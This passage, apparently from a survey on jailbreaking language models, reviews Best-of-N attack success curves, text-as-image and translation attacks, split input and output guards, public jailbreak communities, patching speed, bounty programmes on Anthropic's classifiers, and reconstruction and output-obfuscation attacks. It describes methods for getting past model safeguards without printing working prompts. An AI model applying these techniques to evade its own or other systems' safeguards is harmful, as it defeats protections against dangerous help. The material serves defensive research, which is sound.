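In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) measured how far an attacker gets without knowing any weak channel. In Best-of-N sampling, the attacker makes random changes to a request, sends it, and repeats this until the model gives a harmful answer or the tries run out. The refusals aren't used to choose later changes. The changes affect spelling and capital letters in text, typeface, colour and layout in images that show the written request, and features such as pitch and speed in speech.

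The researchers used 159 requests from HarmBench, another public test set, and people reviewed the answers that the automatic judge flagged. The success rate here is the share of requests that got at least one harmful answer within the allowed number of tries.

| Model | Text, 10,000 tries | Image, 7,200 tries | Speech, 7,200 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (Realtime version for speech) | 89% | 56% | 71% |
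| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78% | 33% | No speech input |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50% | 25% | 59% |

A single unaltered attempt at a request succeeded against Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.6% of the time. Trying 100 randomly altered versions of each request got an answer to 41% of the requests, and trying 10,000 got an answer to 78%. With 500 tries per request, altering the text succeeded 3.5 to 22 times as often as repeating it unaltered, depending on the model.

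Undirected search rarely found a version of a request that worked reliably. When the researchers sent a successful version again, it worked only 30% of the time in text, 25% in images and 15% in speech. They found no pattern linking the successful changes to the content of the requests. The method gets an attacker individual answers, partly by luck, but falls far short of a universal jailbreak.

All three models are old, and the researchers had switched off Gemini's optional safety filter, reasoning that an attacker would do the same. A provider that counts refusals would also have thousands of opportunities to notice such a search. But attackers can shorten it. With a known jailbreak in front of each request, Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 74% after 274 tries instead of about 6,000. (FAR.AI's test in 2026, described later, combined many more techniques.)

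### From one try to ten thousand

If each try has a chance *p* of success, the chance that at least one of *N* independent tries succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ, which becomes large with enough tries even when *p* is very small. If *p* is 0.1%, a developer who tests the request a hundred times has about a 90% chance of seeing no failures, but an attacker who tries 10,000 times will almost certainly succeed.

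Real curves rise much more slowly than this. The attack success rate against Claude 3.5 Sonnet was 41% after 100 tries and 78% after 10,000. If every request had the same *p*, the 41% figure would imply a *p* of about 0.5%, and the success rate would have passed 99% after 1,000 tries.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, reanalysed the Best-of-N data and explained the difference. Each request follows the formula, but *p* varies enormously between requests. The easy requests succeed within a few tries, and after that the overall success rate depends on the hard ones.

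A made-up example shows how strong this effect is. It compares four equal groups of requests, with a *p* of 10%, 1%, 0.1% and 0.01%, to requests that all have the average *p*, about 2.8%.

| Tries | All requests alike | Four different groups |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 3% |
| 10 | 25% | 19% |
| 100 | 94% | 43% |
| 1,000 | Nearly 100% | 68% |
| 10,000 | Nearly 100% | 91% |

Both sets look the same to a developer who tries each request once. After 100 tries per request, the safeguards have failed on almost every request in one set but still work on more than half of those in the other. In the mixed set, each tenfold increase in tries defeats the safeguards on most of the remaining requests in one more group.

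Hughes and colleagues described their own curves with a power law. If *S* is the success rate after *N* tries, then

−log *S* = *a* × *N*⁻ᵇ,

where *a* and *b* are constants for each model and medium. As *N* grows, the right-hand side shrinks towards zero and *S* approaches 100%. The two figures for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 41% and 78%, give a *b* of roughly 0.28, which means that ten times as many tries divide −log *S* by about 1.9. Continued at the same pace, the curve would reach 88% after 100,000 tries and 93% after a million.

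To check such forecasts, Hughes and colleagues fitted the law to the first 1,000 tries and predicted the final success rate after 7,200 or 10,000 tries. The predictions were off by 4.6 percentage points on average. A developer could therefore run a fairly small test and estimate what an attacker with about ten times as many tries would achieve, at least with this method. The forecasts were consistently too low for the models on which the attack ended up succeeding most often.

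Schaeffer and colleagues showed where the exponent *b* comes from. After *N* tries, the requests that have not yet succeeded are mostly those with a *p* below about 1/*N*. If the share of requests with a *p* below some small value *x* shrinks in proportion to *x*ᵇ, then the share of requests that have not succeeded after *N* tries follows a power law, shrinking in proportion to *N*⁻ᵇ. They also proved that, under mild conditions, a true power law appears only if the hardest requests are distributed this way. The curve for Llama 3 8B rose faster than a power law, which is consistent with the theory. The attack succeeded on every request within the budget, so there was no long tail of very hard requests.

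Researchers disagree about whether the power law holds far beyond the measured range. *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (2026) predicts power-law growth for weak attacks and much faster, exponential growth for strong ones. In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) argues that there is no clean power law, because the exponent grows slowly with *N*. Biroli's model uses a distribution of *p* with fewer extremely hard requests than a power law needs. When fitted to at most 100 altered versions per request, the model predicted the results for 10,000. On this view, the sudden acceleration is probably an artefact of small test sets, because once every other request in the set has succeeded, the curve depends only on the hardest one.

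Biroli tested only five open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, mostly by adding noise inside the model, which users of a commercial service cannot do. Still, a growing exponent would fit the forecasts that came out too low, and would mean a developer who extrapolates from a short test underestimates a patient attacker.

Requests that are hard to get past one model tend to be hard to get past others. Hughes and colleagues ranked requests by the number of tries they needed and found correlations of 0.6 to 0.8 between most models. Sarabamoun's lower figure of 0.43 isn't directly comparable, because it concerns the success of attacks rather than the difficulty of requests. Models may protect against roughly the same requests but be vulnerable to different disguises.

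### Words drawn as pictures

In the Best-of-N tests, attacks succeeded less often through images than through text. With 7,200 tries on GPT-4o, the success rate was 56% for images and 87% for text. Derner and Batistič (2025), in *Beyond Words*, found the reverse on another model when they varied language and medium together. They machine-translated harmful English prompts into six languages and sent each version once as text and once as an image of the same words in plain black letters on white. They did this for three samples of 140 prompts. The figures below show the share of prompts that drew a harmful answer from GPT-4.1 mini, averaged over the samples.

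| Language | As text | As an image |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1% | 5% |
| Spanish | 1% | 10% |
| French | 1% | 13% |
| Czech | 1% | 15% |
| German | 2% | 19% |
| Slovenian | 2% | 21% |
| Valencian | 1% | 32% |

A developer who tested all seven languages as text would find no gap, because every rate is 1% or 2%, and one who tested images in English would find only a small gap. Developers would find the 32% rate only if they tested images in the other languages too.

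The effect is not universal. On Llama 4 Scout, sending requests as images instead of text lowered the rate of harmful answers from 11% to 4% in English but raised it from 5% to 22% in Slovenian. Adding a well-known jailbreak prompt to the image lowered GPT-4.1 mini's rate in most languages, possibly because the model recognised the prompt as an attack. Derner and Batistič relied on one automatic judge and did not measure how much translation errors affected the results. Such errors alone would hardly explain why the same Valencian words drew harmful answers so much more often as an image than as text.

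### Separating the guard's refusals from the model's

Published safety figures usually combine the input guard's refusals with the model's own. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, counted them separately. Their guards return the same fixed sentence for every blocked request and never pass the request to the model. The paper therefore attributes replies that match this sentence exactly to the guard, and all other refusals to the model. The guard's share is the number of blocked requests divided by the total number of refusals.

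The simplest test used 100 undisguised harmful requests, each sent first as text and then as an image of the same words with a neutral sentence in the text field. Of the three guards, WildGuard and Llama Guard 3 read only text, while GuardReasoner-VL also reads images.

| Guard | Blocked as text | Blocked as an image |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 81 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
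| GuardReasoner-VL | 99 of 100 | 99 of 100 |

The text-only guards also let through 200 harmless image requests. They gave every image request the same verdict because they never received the images, so more training on harmful text could not have changed the result.

The damage from such a gap depends on the model behind the guard. Qwen3-VL-8B, the model in this test, gave harmful answers to only 6% of the image requests even without a guard. Pixtral-12B gave harmful answers to 60% without a guard, and the two text-only guards barely changed that rate (59% and 61%). GuardReasoner-VL reduced it to 2%.

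The total number of refusals can hide a guard's failure on one channel. On a third model, InternVL3-8B, the system refused 100 of 100 image requests with GuardReasoner-VL and 91 with a text-only guard, so the two setups look almost equally safe. But GuardReasoner-VL produced 99 of the 100 refusals in its setup, while the text-only guard produced none of the 91. If the developer replaced InternVL3-8B with a model as compliant as Pixtral-12B, the system with the text-only guard would lose nearly all its protection on the image channel, even though the guard hadn't changed.

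Zhang and colleagues then disguised the requests as programming tasks or formal logic but left them in the text, where WildGuard could read them. Out of every 100 requests, the guard blocked 28 to 30 and the model refused another 33 to 45, depending on the run. In the main run, the guard accounted for 41% to 45% of the requests stopped, so the model still stopped most of them.

For comparison, the researchers showed the guard the original request while the model still received the disguised one. WildGuard now blocked 98 of 100, and its share rose to 99%. A guard in real use doesn't see the original request, because an attacker sends only the disguised version. But a test program can show the guard the original by accident. A widely used set of image attacks stores the two versions side by side, and the programmer has to know which one the guard should read. Zhang and colleagues checked the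 code of four other test programs and found no published result that this mistake had inflated, so for now it is mainly a potential problem.

The last arrangement kept the disguised request in the text and added an unrelated picture. The picture activated ECSO, a defence that has the model check whether its own first answer was harmful and, if so, write a new answer without the image. The tested version of ECSO runs only when a request includes an image. Disguised requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite succeeded 69% of the time without a defence, 68% with ECSO, and 5% with ECSO and the unrelated picture. On other models a blank white picture worked about as well, so the defence was triggered by the presence of an image rather than its content.

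Even then, most of the improvement came from how the test was set up. ECSO had received the original request, and its final step answered that instead of the disguised version. When ECSO got only what an attacker would send, the picture lowered the success rate by 3 points instead of 63, a change too small to distinguish from chance. On the Gemini models, the setup with the best safety result also refused between 74% and 100% of comparable harmless requests.

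## Public collections of jailbreaks and how fast developers patch them

An attacker can skip the search for a weak channel by copying a jailbreak that someone else found. Since late 2022, people have posted jailbreaks on forums, chat servers and websites, where other users try them, rewrite them and pass them on. Sharing divides the work of finding jailbreaks among many people, but each one works only until the developer patches it.

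### From a chat server to a public website

In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 15,140 prompts shared between December 2022 and December 2023 from 14 sources: three Reddit forums, six Discord servers, three websites and two existing datasets. Users had labelled 1,405 of the prompts as jailbreaks, mostly with tags. To check the labels, three people independently relabelled 200 jailbreaks and 200 ordinary prompts, and they agreed with one another almost perfectly.

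To find jailbreaks that were versions of one another, the researchers counted the single-character changes needed to turn one prompt into the other for every pair. They linked the pairs that were similar enough and used a clustering algorithm to sort the linked prompts into 131 groups of similar texts, which the paper calls "communities".

About nine in ten families of jailbreak prompts had fewer than nine prompts. A typical small family appeared on two sources, came from two accounts and lasted 42 days. The large families appeared on seven sources and came from 24 accounts on average, and people kept posting new versions for 208 days. Shen and colleagues suggest that users copy and vary the prompts that work and soon drop the rest.

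New jailbreak families usually appeared first on Reddit or Discord and reached the websites an average of 23 days later. But one family took 142 days to get from Discord to Reddit and 109 to get to the websites. The people sharing it on Discord had asked others not to repost it in public, so it would escape detection.

From September 2023, websites supplied more than three quarters of the jailbreak prompts in the collection, but Discord remained an important starting point. *PrompTrend* (2025), a later project, tracked jailbreaks across online communities and found that 42.9% appeared first on Discord.

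### Who shares jailbreaks, and why

Shen and colleagues counted 803 accounts that had posted jailbreaks, 632 of them only once. Another 28 accounts kept refining and posting jailbreaks for more than 100 days, averaging nine prompts each. The busiest account posted 36 prompts on three Discord servers over 250 days and moved on from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 and Google's Bard as those models appeared.

Posting records don't show why people attack language models. In the weeks after ChatGPT's release, Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023) interviewed 28 people who did, including research scientists, a penetration tester, an artist and someone who handled inventory at a cannabis farm. The interviewees' main motives were curiosity and fun, along with some concern about the harm the models might do. The paper, *Summon a Demon and Bind It*, describes the activity as non-malicious and heavily dependent on teamwork.

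That description probably fits the people who publish jailbreaks better than the people who use them. The researchers approached the most frequent posters in public discussions, then asked them to recommend others. Someone who quietly sought a jailbreak for fraud was unlikely to be included.

Publishing jailbreaks can also earn a reputation. Inie and colleagues report that a few prolific contributors became so well known that model developers drew on their collections. On the website JailbreakChat, users voted prompts up or down, and the site listed those with the most net votes first. This ranking gave contributors recognition and showed newcomers which prompt to try first. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025), a study of detecting jailbreaks as they change, treats the votes as a signal of how well a prompt had worked over time.

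In interviews for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), academics who study red teaming said they were also motivated by gaps in existing methods, the influence of their organisations and a wish to make models safer. Some became interested by watching ordinary users. One team began its work after finding a forum where anonymous users discussed how to "tame" a humanlike chatbot.

People also make money from jailbreaks. Shen and colleagues saw users package a jailbreak with a model and offer it on a website, and they cite earlier work on underground services that misuse public models. There is also a legal market. In *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, Hall (2026) describes 0DIN, a bounty programme that pays researchers to report jailbreaks and pays more for more serious ones.

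Protest against restrictions is harder to document than the other motives, but it is easy to see in the language jailbreakers use. The oldest large family of jailbreaks in the 2023 collection casts the model as a character who has broken free of its developer's rules, and one of the best-known jailbreakers calls himself Pliny the Liberator.

Public collections matter less if anyone can write a jailbreak. *Don't Listen To Me* (2024) studied 92 people with different kinds of expertise as they tried to write them. According to Inie and colleagues' summary of the study, people without computing training could write effective jailbreaks, but those who rated their own knowledge of jailbreaking higher tended to succeed more often.

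### A disputed claim about Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, shortly after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, Pliny announced that he had "liberated" it. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, he said a method involving several AI agents had produced useful information on cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation. He posted screenshots and a text that he presented as the model's internal instructions.

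Anthropic replied that this was not a jailbreak of Fable 5's safety systems. It told SecurityWeek that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5 and that the others contained only general information that was already public. Pliny had got the model to continue after it refused, which Anthropic called a long-standing weakness of nearly all language models. Separate classifiers enforce the strongest protections, and Anthropic said a review of recent usage had found no case of anyone bypassing its safeguards to obtain dangerous content.

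The two sides seem to define a successful jailbreak differently. For Wei and colleagues, a jailbreak succeeds if the model gives an on-topic reply to a request it would otherwise refuse. Anthropic also requires meaningful help with a high-risk activity, which would normally mean getting past the guards as well as the model's refusals. Pliny could have met Wei and colleagues' definition without meeting Anthropic's.

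An outsider can't tell from screenshots which of them is right. That would take the full conversations, a record of which model wrote each answer (in sensitive areas, the service switches from Fable 5 to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8), and an expert's opinion on whether the answers add anything to public sources. SecurityWeek's article includes none of these. Anthropic's review of its own logs is better evidence than a screenshot, but it isn't independent either.

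Hall blames Pliny's posts for the government order that led Anthropic to suspend the model days later. Willison (2026), relaying an account by Kate Moussouris, traces the order instead to a finding about repairing insecure code.

### How long published jailbreaks kept working

Shen and colleagues tested 55 prompts, five from each of the 11 largest families, on 390 questions covering 13 topics that OpenAI's usage policy restricted. They asked each model every question five times with every prompt. The success rate is the share of attempts that got an actual answer.

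The March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 answered 41% of the time without any jailbreak, because the topics included legal advice and political lobbying, where it seldom refused. Questions about illegal activity show the effect of jailbreaks more clearly, since the rate rose from 5% without a jailbreak to 52% with the average one and 100% with the best. Across all topics, five prompts succeeded more than 95% of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The oldest of the five had been online for over 240 days, but nobody tested whether it worked throughout that period.

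Three dated versions of GPT-3.5 show when the defences changed. The researchers also tried 129 prompts from the smaller families on each version.

| Version of GPT-3.5 | No jailbreak | Large families, average | Large families, best prompt | Small families, average | Small families, best prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2023 | 41% | 69% | 99.8% | 64% | 100% |
| 13 June 2023 | 41% | 67% | 99.7% | 61% | 100% |
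| 6 November 2023 | 42% | 10% | 48% | 16% | 87% |

The first prompt in the oldest large family of jailbreaks appeared on 8 January 2023. Five months later, public jailbreaks still worked almost as well as before on OpenAI's June version. They mostly failed on the November version, ten months after that first prompt. Patching was therefore slow in 2023, at least in these versions, though the dates don't show when in the second half of the year OpenAI made the change.

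The November version refused even to add 1 and 1 when the request was inside an old jailbreak prompt. Shen and colleagues inferred that OpenAI had added an undisclosed safeguard against the prompts themselves. This worked well against exact copies but much less well against edited prompts. Changing 5% of the words raised the best prompt's success rate from 48% to 78%, and changing 10% raised it to 86%. On average, it took fewer than ten rewordings to beat the original prompt's rate.

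The table also shows an advantage for more obscure jailbreaks. The best prompt from a small family still worked 87% of the time in November, compared with 48% for the best from a large family. Three prompts from small families stayed above 80%, two from Discord and one from a website. OpenAI may have concentrated on the most widely circulated prompts, but the small families also supplied more prompts to the test and so had more chances to include one that kept working.

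Published jailbreaks seem to do much worse against later models. In *PrompTrend*, attacks collected from Discord succeeded 2.8% of the time, those from Reddit 2.1% and those from GitHub 1.3%. Its prompts and questions differed from those used in 2023, so the size of the drop means little. Hall reports that 0DIN ran its whole catalogue of known jailbreaks against each new Anthropic model, and 130 worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5.

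The last of these counts is a minimum, since Anthropic suspended Fable 5 before the test was complete. Hall doesn't give the size of the catalogue or define a working jailbreak, so the counts can't be turned into success rates. 0DIN also sells a scanner for this kind of testing, so it has an interest in finding that no model is ever fully safe. Even so, 91 working jailbreaks on Opus 4.8 is a lot for techniques that were already catalogued when the model came out.

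### Tactics that outlast a prompt

Blocking a jailbreak prompt does not necessarily block the tactic behind it. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) catalogued many such tactics from two public collections of real chatbot conversations, whose users had not been asked to attempt jailbreaks. The researchers took messages from exchanges that OpenAI's moderation tool had flagged and kept the 16,854 that got a harmful answer from a lightly safety-trained model. They read about 200 by hand and defined 35 tactics, then used GPT-4 to search the messages for these and for new ones, such as hiding harmful content in humour.

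The researchers found 105,438 instances of jailbreak tactics in the conversations and merged them into 5,688 distinct clusters. A collection of 666 public jailbreak prompts yielded only 510 clusters. Much of this difference comes from the larger number of messages in the conversations, because each message used about six tactics in both collections. This larger set included many tactics that no public list contained.

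The researchers then had a language model combine randomly chosen tactics into new attacks on 159 harmful requests. These attacks got GPT-4 to answer 80% of the requests, about the same as the 79% for PAIR, an established automated method. The new method was better than PAIR at finding several different attacks for the same request. The researchers measured how often each method found one, two, three, four and five clearly different successful attacks within 30 tries. The average of these five rates was 60% for the new method and 45% for PAIR. An attacker with a stock of tactics can therefore replace a blocked prompt fairly easily.

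The researchers also used the same inventory for defence, turning it into a public training set of 262,000 prompts with suitable responses. Two of its four categories contain harmless prompts, including some written in the style of a jailbreak, to train models to respond to what the user wants as well as to the form of the message. Such examples should prevent errors like the refusal to add 1 and 1. In the researchers' experiments, models needed all four categories to resist attacks without refusing too many harmless requests, and adding more of this data improved safety without reducing general ability.

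### Retraining a guard from one example

In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) assume that some jailbreaks will always get through, and ask how much a developer can block after seeing only a few successful attacks of a new type.

In their main technique, jailbreak proliferation, the developer finds one successful jailbreak and gives it to a language model, which summarises the strategy and writes similar attacks for other harmful requests. The researchers made 1,000 attempts at this for each type of attack, then retrained a guard, Llama Guard 2, on the results and ordinary user messages.

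The study tested six types of attack on three systems, whose main models were GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. For each type, the guard's examples came from a known form of the attack, and an unfamiliar variant was held back for testing. With ciphers, for example, the guard trained on two encodings and was then tested on Morse code. The success rate is the share of attack attempts that got a harmful answer.

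With one example of each type, retraining cut the success rate by 99.6% on the known forms and by 93.6% on the unfamiliar variants. An attack that had worked 50% of the time would then work 0.2% of the time in its known form and about 3% of the time as an unfamiliar variant. Much of the reduction came from proliferation. The success rate over both kinds of test was 12% when the guard trained only on repeated copies of the original examples, compared with about 1.3% when it trained on the 1,000 attempts.

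Peng and colleagues compared this with four other defences, including a filter of text patterns that a language model wrote and refined. The filter also did very well on the known forms, cutting their success more than fifteenfold after one example, but it lost much more of its effect on the variants. Similarly, in November 2023, rewording revived prompts that had stopped working on GPT-3.5.

The retrained guard blocked only slightly more harmless messages, partly because the researchers had adjusted its threshold to keep that rate steady. They also note that it had trained on messages from the same collection they used for this test, which probably helped. Updates to deployed systems can cause more false positives. After complaints in June 2026 about Fable 5's safeguards against helping with advanced AI development, an Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that users might see more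 of them while the company refined its classifiers against new threats.

The experiment leaves out two difficult parts of patching. It assumes that the developer can recognise a successful jailbreak afterwards, and it measures how many examples are needed but not how long it takes someone to notice the first one. The variants were also static, so nobody revised an attack in response to the retrained guard's replies. Peng and colleagues say that attackers who know the method may be able to design around it.

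### The argument over publishing

Publishing a jailbreak lets more people use it but usually shortens how long it works. Suppose five people share a jailbreak privately and it works for 200 days, for a total of 1,000 person-days of use. If they publish it and 2,000 people use it, the developer has to patch it within half a day to keep the total from rising, and no patch in the 2023 data was nearly that fast.

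Person-days are a crude measure, because most of the 2,000 may just be curious, while the five may intend harm. A criminal group with a secret jailbreak could do more damage than thousands of people who use a famous one to make a chatbot swear. But the example does show that publication has to speed up the repair by at least as much as it multiplies the number of dangerous users.

Telling the developer privately avoids this problem. Peng and colleagues needed only one example of each type of attack, which a single confidential report can supply. They recommend encouraging such reports and paying bounties for them. For a single company's model, posting the full prompt seems to add little unless the company ignores the report.

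Companies sometimes fail to respond to reports of jailbreaks. Shen and colleagues reported their findings to OpenAI, ZhipuAI, Databricks, LMSYS and the website FlowGPT, and only LMSYS had acknowledged them by the time they submitted their paper, though they also mention that FlowGPT's security team opened an investigation. A researcher who gets no reply may reasonably think that publicity is the only way to get a flaw fixed.

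The better argument for publishing jailbreaks is that they can also work on other developers' models. The most effective prompts in the 2023 collection, written mainly for ChatGPT, also worked 91% of the time on Google's PaLM 2 and 95% on the open model Vicuna. A private report to OpenAI would not have helped protect those models. Small developers may also have little traffic of their own to learn from, unlike large ones. *WildTeaming at Scale* notes that the leading developers kept their safety training data closed even when they released their models, which makes public collections more valuable to others.

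Those others can get most of the benefit from a training set of older attacks, or from a description of a tactic with its measured success rate, without a ranked list of prompts that work today. These alternatives also give an imitator less to copy. A capable attacker can still use them, as the recombined tactics showed, and FAR.AI's 2026 test, described later, also built on public techniques. Developers of open models can't patch copies that people have already downloaded, so a jailbreak published against one of these models may keep working for as long as anyone uses the copy.

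How well rapid patching protects people depends on the harm. Peng and colleagues expect it to work best where each failure does little damage, or where an attacker needs a long series of answers and the developer has time to notice. A patch that follows the first successful attack comes too late if a single answer is enough to cause a catastrophe.

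## Bounties on Anthropic's input and output classifiers, 2024 to 2026

Peng and colleagues recommended paying people to report jailbreaks privately. Anthropic has done so for several generations of its guards and published the counts. The payments also attract adaptive attackers, who revise their methods whenever the guard blocks them.

### Written rules and synthetic examples

The guards start from a plain-language list of content to block and content to allow, which Sharma and colleagues call a constitution. In the version for chemical weapons, the blocked categories include acquiring restricted chemicals and scaling up their production. The allowed ones include school chemistry, common medicines and the properties of household products.

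A language model without safety training writes questions for every category, then writes harmful and harmless answers. Another model removes any accidental refusals. The researchers then create more examples by applying the translations and other transformations mentioned earlier. For the guards in the first bounty, they also gave a model descriptions of known jailbreaks and had it write new ones, some spread over several messages.

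Leaving out training examples based on the allowed categories made the guards far less robust, because developers set the blocking threshold to keep false positives low. If a guard gives ordinary chemistry questions high scores, developers have to set a high threshold, and more harmful requests then fall below it. The allowed list even includes phishing and counterfeiting, so that the guard learns to recognise only chemical weapons.

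Sharma and colleagues first tried training the main model not to give harmful answers, but the improvement did not reliably carry over from ordinary text to code. When they used separate classifiers as guards, robustness generally improved with larger classifiers, more training data and more kinds of transformation. They tested later guards on 5,681 jailbreak attempts whose techniques and transformations were absent from the training data. Claude 3.5 Sonnet blocked 14% of the attempts on its own and 95% with the guards.

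These guards raised the refusal rate on 5,000 ordinary conversations by 0.38 percentage points, too small a change to distinguish from chance. But they wrongly blocked 26% of the chemistry questions in GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, compared with 1.5% in an easier test. The average false-positive rate therefore understated the effect on chemists.

### The first bounty

The first bounty tested an earlier and much stricter prototype. Anthropic ran it with HackerOne, a company that organises bounty programmes. About 800 people applied, and Claude 3 Opus scored their applications for effort, skill and ethics. Anthropic invited 405 people. About 183 of them became active, which meant sending at least 15 queries and being blocked by the guards at least three times.

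Participants received ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, along with a description of the system. They had to find one jailbreak method that worked on all ten. To grade the answers, the researchers had a model without safeguards answer each question and turned the key points into a checklist. An answer passed if it scored at least half as well on the checklist as that model's answers did on average. Participants could earn up to $15,000 per report, depending on how many questions it answered. For most of the programme, they learned which answers had passed and could resubmit once.

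Anthropic received 113 reports and paid $95,000. The researchers excluded 28 reports, most because they didn't apply or attacked the wrong subject. None of the remaining reports answered all ten questions, but nine answered more than six. When the researchers required as much detail as the unguarded model gave, no report answered more than five, and the best participant reached six by combining several reports.

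| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| People invited | 405 |
| Active participants | About 183 |
| Estimated hours | 4,720 |
| Reports | 113 |
| Reports answering all ten questions | 0 |
| Share of ordinary traffic refused | About 44% |

The number of hours is a rough estimate. The researchers counted the periods in which each person sent a query and adjusted the period length to match the hours 69 participants had reported. The 90% confidence interval runs from 3,242 to 7,417 hours, which is why Anthropic usually says "over 3,000".

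The biggest problem with the result is the refusal rate. The prototype refused 44% of ordinary traffic, which Sharma and colleagues acknowledge was impractically high, and a system that refused everything would have blocked every attack. They later replayed a sample of the participants' prompts against improved guards that refused about 1.7% of traffic, and fewer attacks succeeded. But the participants had written those prompts to beat the prototype, so the replay doesn't show how the improved guards would perform against attacks written to beat them.

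### When the grader is the weakest part

Participants tried encodings, text in images, role-play, long conversations that escalated gradually, and splitting a harmful task into harmless-looking parts. The best reports mostly relied on two simpler methods: paraphrasing a question until it sounded harmless, and getting a very long answer, which was likely to mention more of the points on the checklist.

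Both methods could score well without producing much dangerous information. In one case, a paraphrase drew an answer about a general laboratory procedure that shared vocabulary with the harmful one. This answer earned 8 of 12 points, close to the 10 earned by an answer from the unguarded model, but the researchers judged it less helpful for causing harm.

The researchers concluded that attackers target a system's weakest component, which here was the grading, not the guards. The replayed prompts support this, since even a model with no safety training gave a passing answer to only about 16% of them. The researchers attribute this low rate to participants changing what the questions meant. Safety training lowered the rate to 14%, an input guard to 2%, and input and output guards together to 0.5%.

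The developer is still judging its own guards here. If the grader was too generous, the finding that nobody answered all ten questions still holds, because generous grading can only add successes. But the grading also affected what people tried. An answer with half the detail counted in full, so participants had little reason to look for more, and satisfying the checklist took time away from getting useful instructions. The bounty is therefore weaker evidence of what a determined attacker could have extracted.

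One report at first appeared to contain a universal jailbreak. The output guard had correctly flagged the harmful text, but a fault in the service let participants receive up to 128 more tokens, roughly a paragraph. Sharma and colleagues did not count this as a failure of the guards. That is fair for measuring a classifier, but a guarded system also includes the service around the classifier, and an attacker can exploit a fault in either.

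An output guard can also stop an answer too late even when everything works as designed. In a separate automated test with 10,000 attack outputs, the improved guards stopped most harmful answers in time, but in 117 cases harmful text had already been released.

### The public challenge of February 2025

Anthropic opened a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to the public from 3 to 10 February 2025. Participants had to get through eight levels, each with a question about chemical weapons. Anthropic reported 339 participants, more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours of effort. A chart in its report also shows 339 people passing the first level, so the participant total may leave out those who failed it.

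Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days. Four participants, one of them a team of two, did so on the last two days.

| Participants who passed all eight levels | Method |
|---|---|
| One | A universal jailbreak |
| One | A borderline case that needed substantial changes for some questions |
| Two | Several separate jailbreaks |

Anthropic had offered $10,000 to the first participant to pass every level and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* confirms that Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

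Unlike in the first bounty, the most successful strategies here included encodings and ciphers, which got past the output guard, along with role-play, prompt injection and replacing harmful words with innocent ones. Encodings may have worked better this time because the earlier prototype blocked almost anything odd, while a system meant for real use had to let more unusual text through. But the two tests also had different questions and participants, so the comparison doesn't establish the cause.

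Some of the problems were again outside the classifiers. VentureBeat's *Anthropic claims new AI security method blocks 95% of jailbreaks* reported an interface bug that let people, including Pliny the Liberator, advance without a jailbreak. The automatic grader, a Claude model, refused to grade about 1% of all submissions and 10% of those for the fourth question. Anthropic estimated that rerunning the grader properly would have changed 0.26% of all outcomes, and it regraded the submissions of the two people who had stopped one level short.

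The challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. Participants learned at once from the grader whether an answer was good enough, while a real attacker might have to try out the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the guards unchanged all week, although on a live service it could have investigated users who kept triggering them and patched the weaknesses those users found.

Willison (2025) criticised the focus on a single universal jailbreak, because a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would also have shown worrying gaps. The two participants who used several jailbreaks also got detailed answers to all eight questions, which supports his point.

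Sharma and colleagues illustrated the reason for this focus with a simple model. Suppose every step of a project must succeed, and a step succeeds 95% of the time with full instructions and 50% of the time with half the detail. Someone who gets full instructions for 60% of the steps and half the detail for the rest succeeds at 77% of steps on average. Over ten steps, the chance of completing the project falls from 60% with full instructions throughout to 7%. Over 50 steps, they calculate that it falls by about five orders of magnitude.

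In the model, a failed step ends the project. As the researchers point out, people can ask again in practice, so the real reduction is probably much smaller. A short project may also need only the few answers that a partial jailbreak provides.

### Judging the question and answer together

In January 2026, Anthropic researchers reported that further testing of the original design had found two classes of attack that exploited the separation between the input guard and the output guard (*Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026).

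In a reconstruction attack, the attacker scatters a harmful request through a longer, harmless-looking text, so the input guard receives only pieces of it, and the model puts them back together. In an output obfuscation attack, the model disguises its answer, sometimes so well that nobody could understand it without the question. A harmless equivalent is a timetable that replaces each city's name with the name of a fruit, so that someone who reads only the answer can't tell which cities it covers.

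The output guard did not receive the user's question, although the system already had it. Like the detectors that Ptacek and Newsham tested, it therefore lacked a second source of information.

The new guard, called an exchange classifier, checks the question first and then rechecks the conversation as the model writes, a few tokens at a time. A scattered request often becomes recognisable once the model starts to reassemble it, and a code word is easier to spot next to the message that introduced it. The researchers didn't need a new training method, because their existing input guard worked well when they gave it the answers too. But it was larger than the old output guard, so checking every answer with it raised the compute used for guarding by about 50%.

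To reduce computation, Anthropic next used two exchange classifiers. A small one checked all traffic and passed about 10% of it to a larger one, which decided whether to block it. Because the small classifier could only escalate a conversation, not block it, its false positives used extra computation but did not annoy users. In the final system, a probe of the main model's internal activity replaced the small classifier, and the decision combined the probe's score with the larger classifier's.

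The researchers tested all four designs with bounties that used eight questions. They counted a jailbreak as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of the questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

| Design | Queries | High-risk findings | Findings per million queries | Ordinary traffic refused | Cost of guarding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
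| Separate input and output guards | 695,000 | 13 | 19 | 0.073% | 100 |
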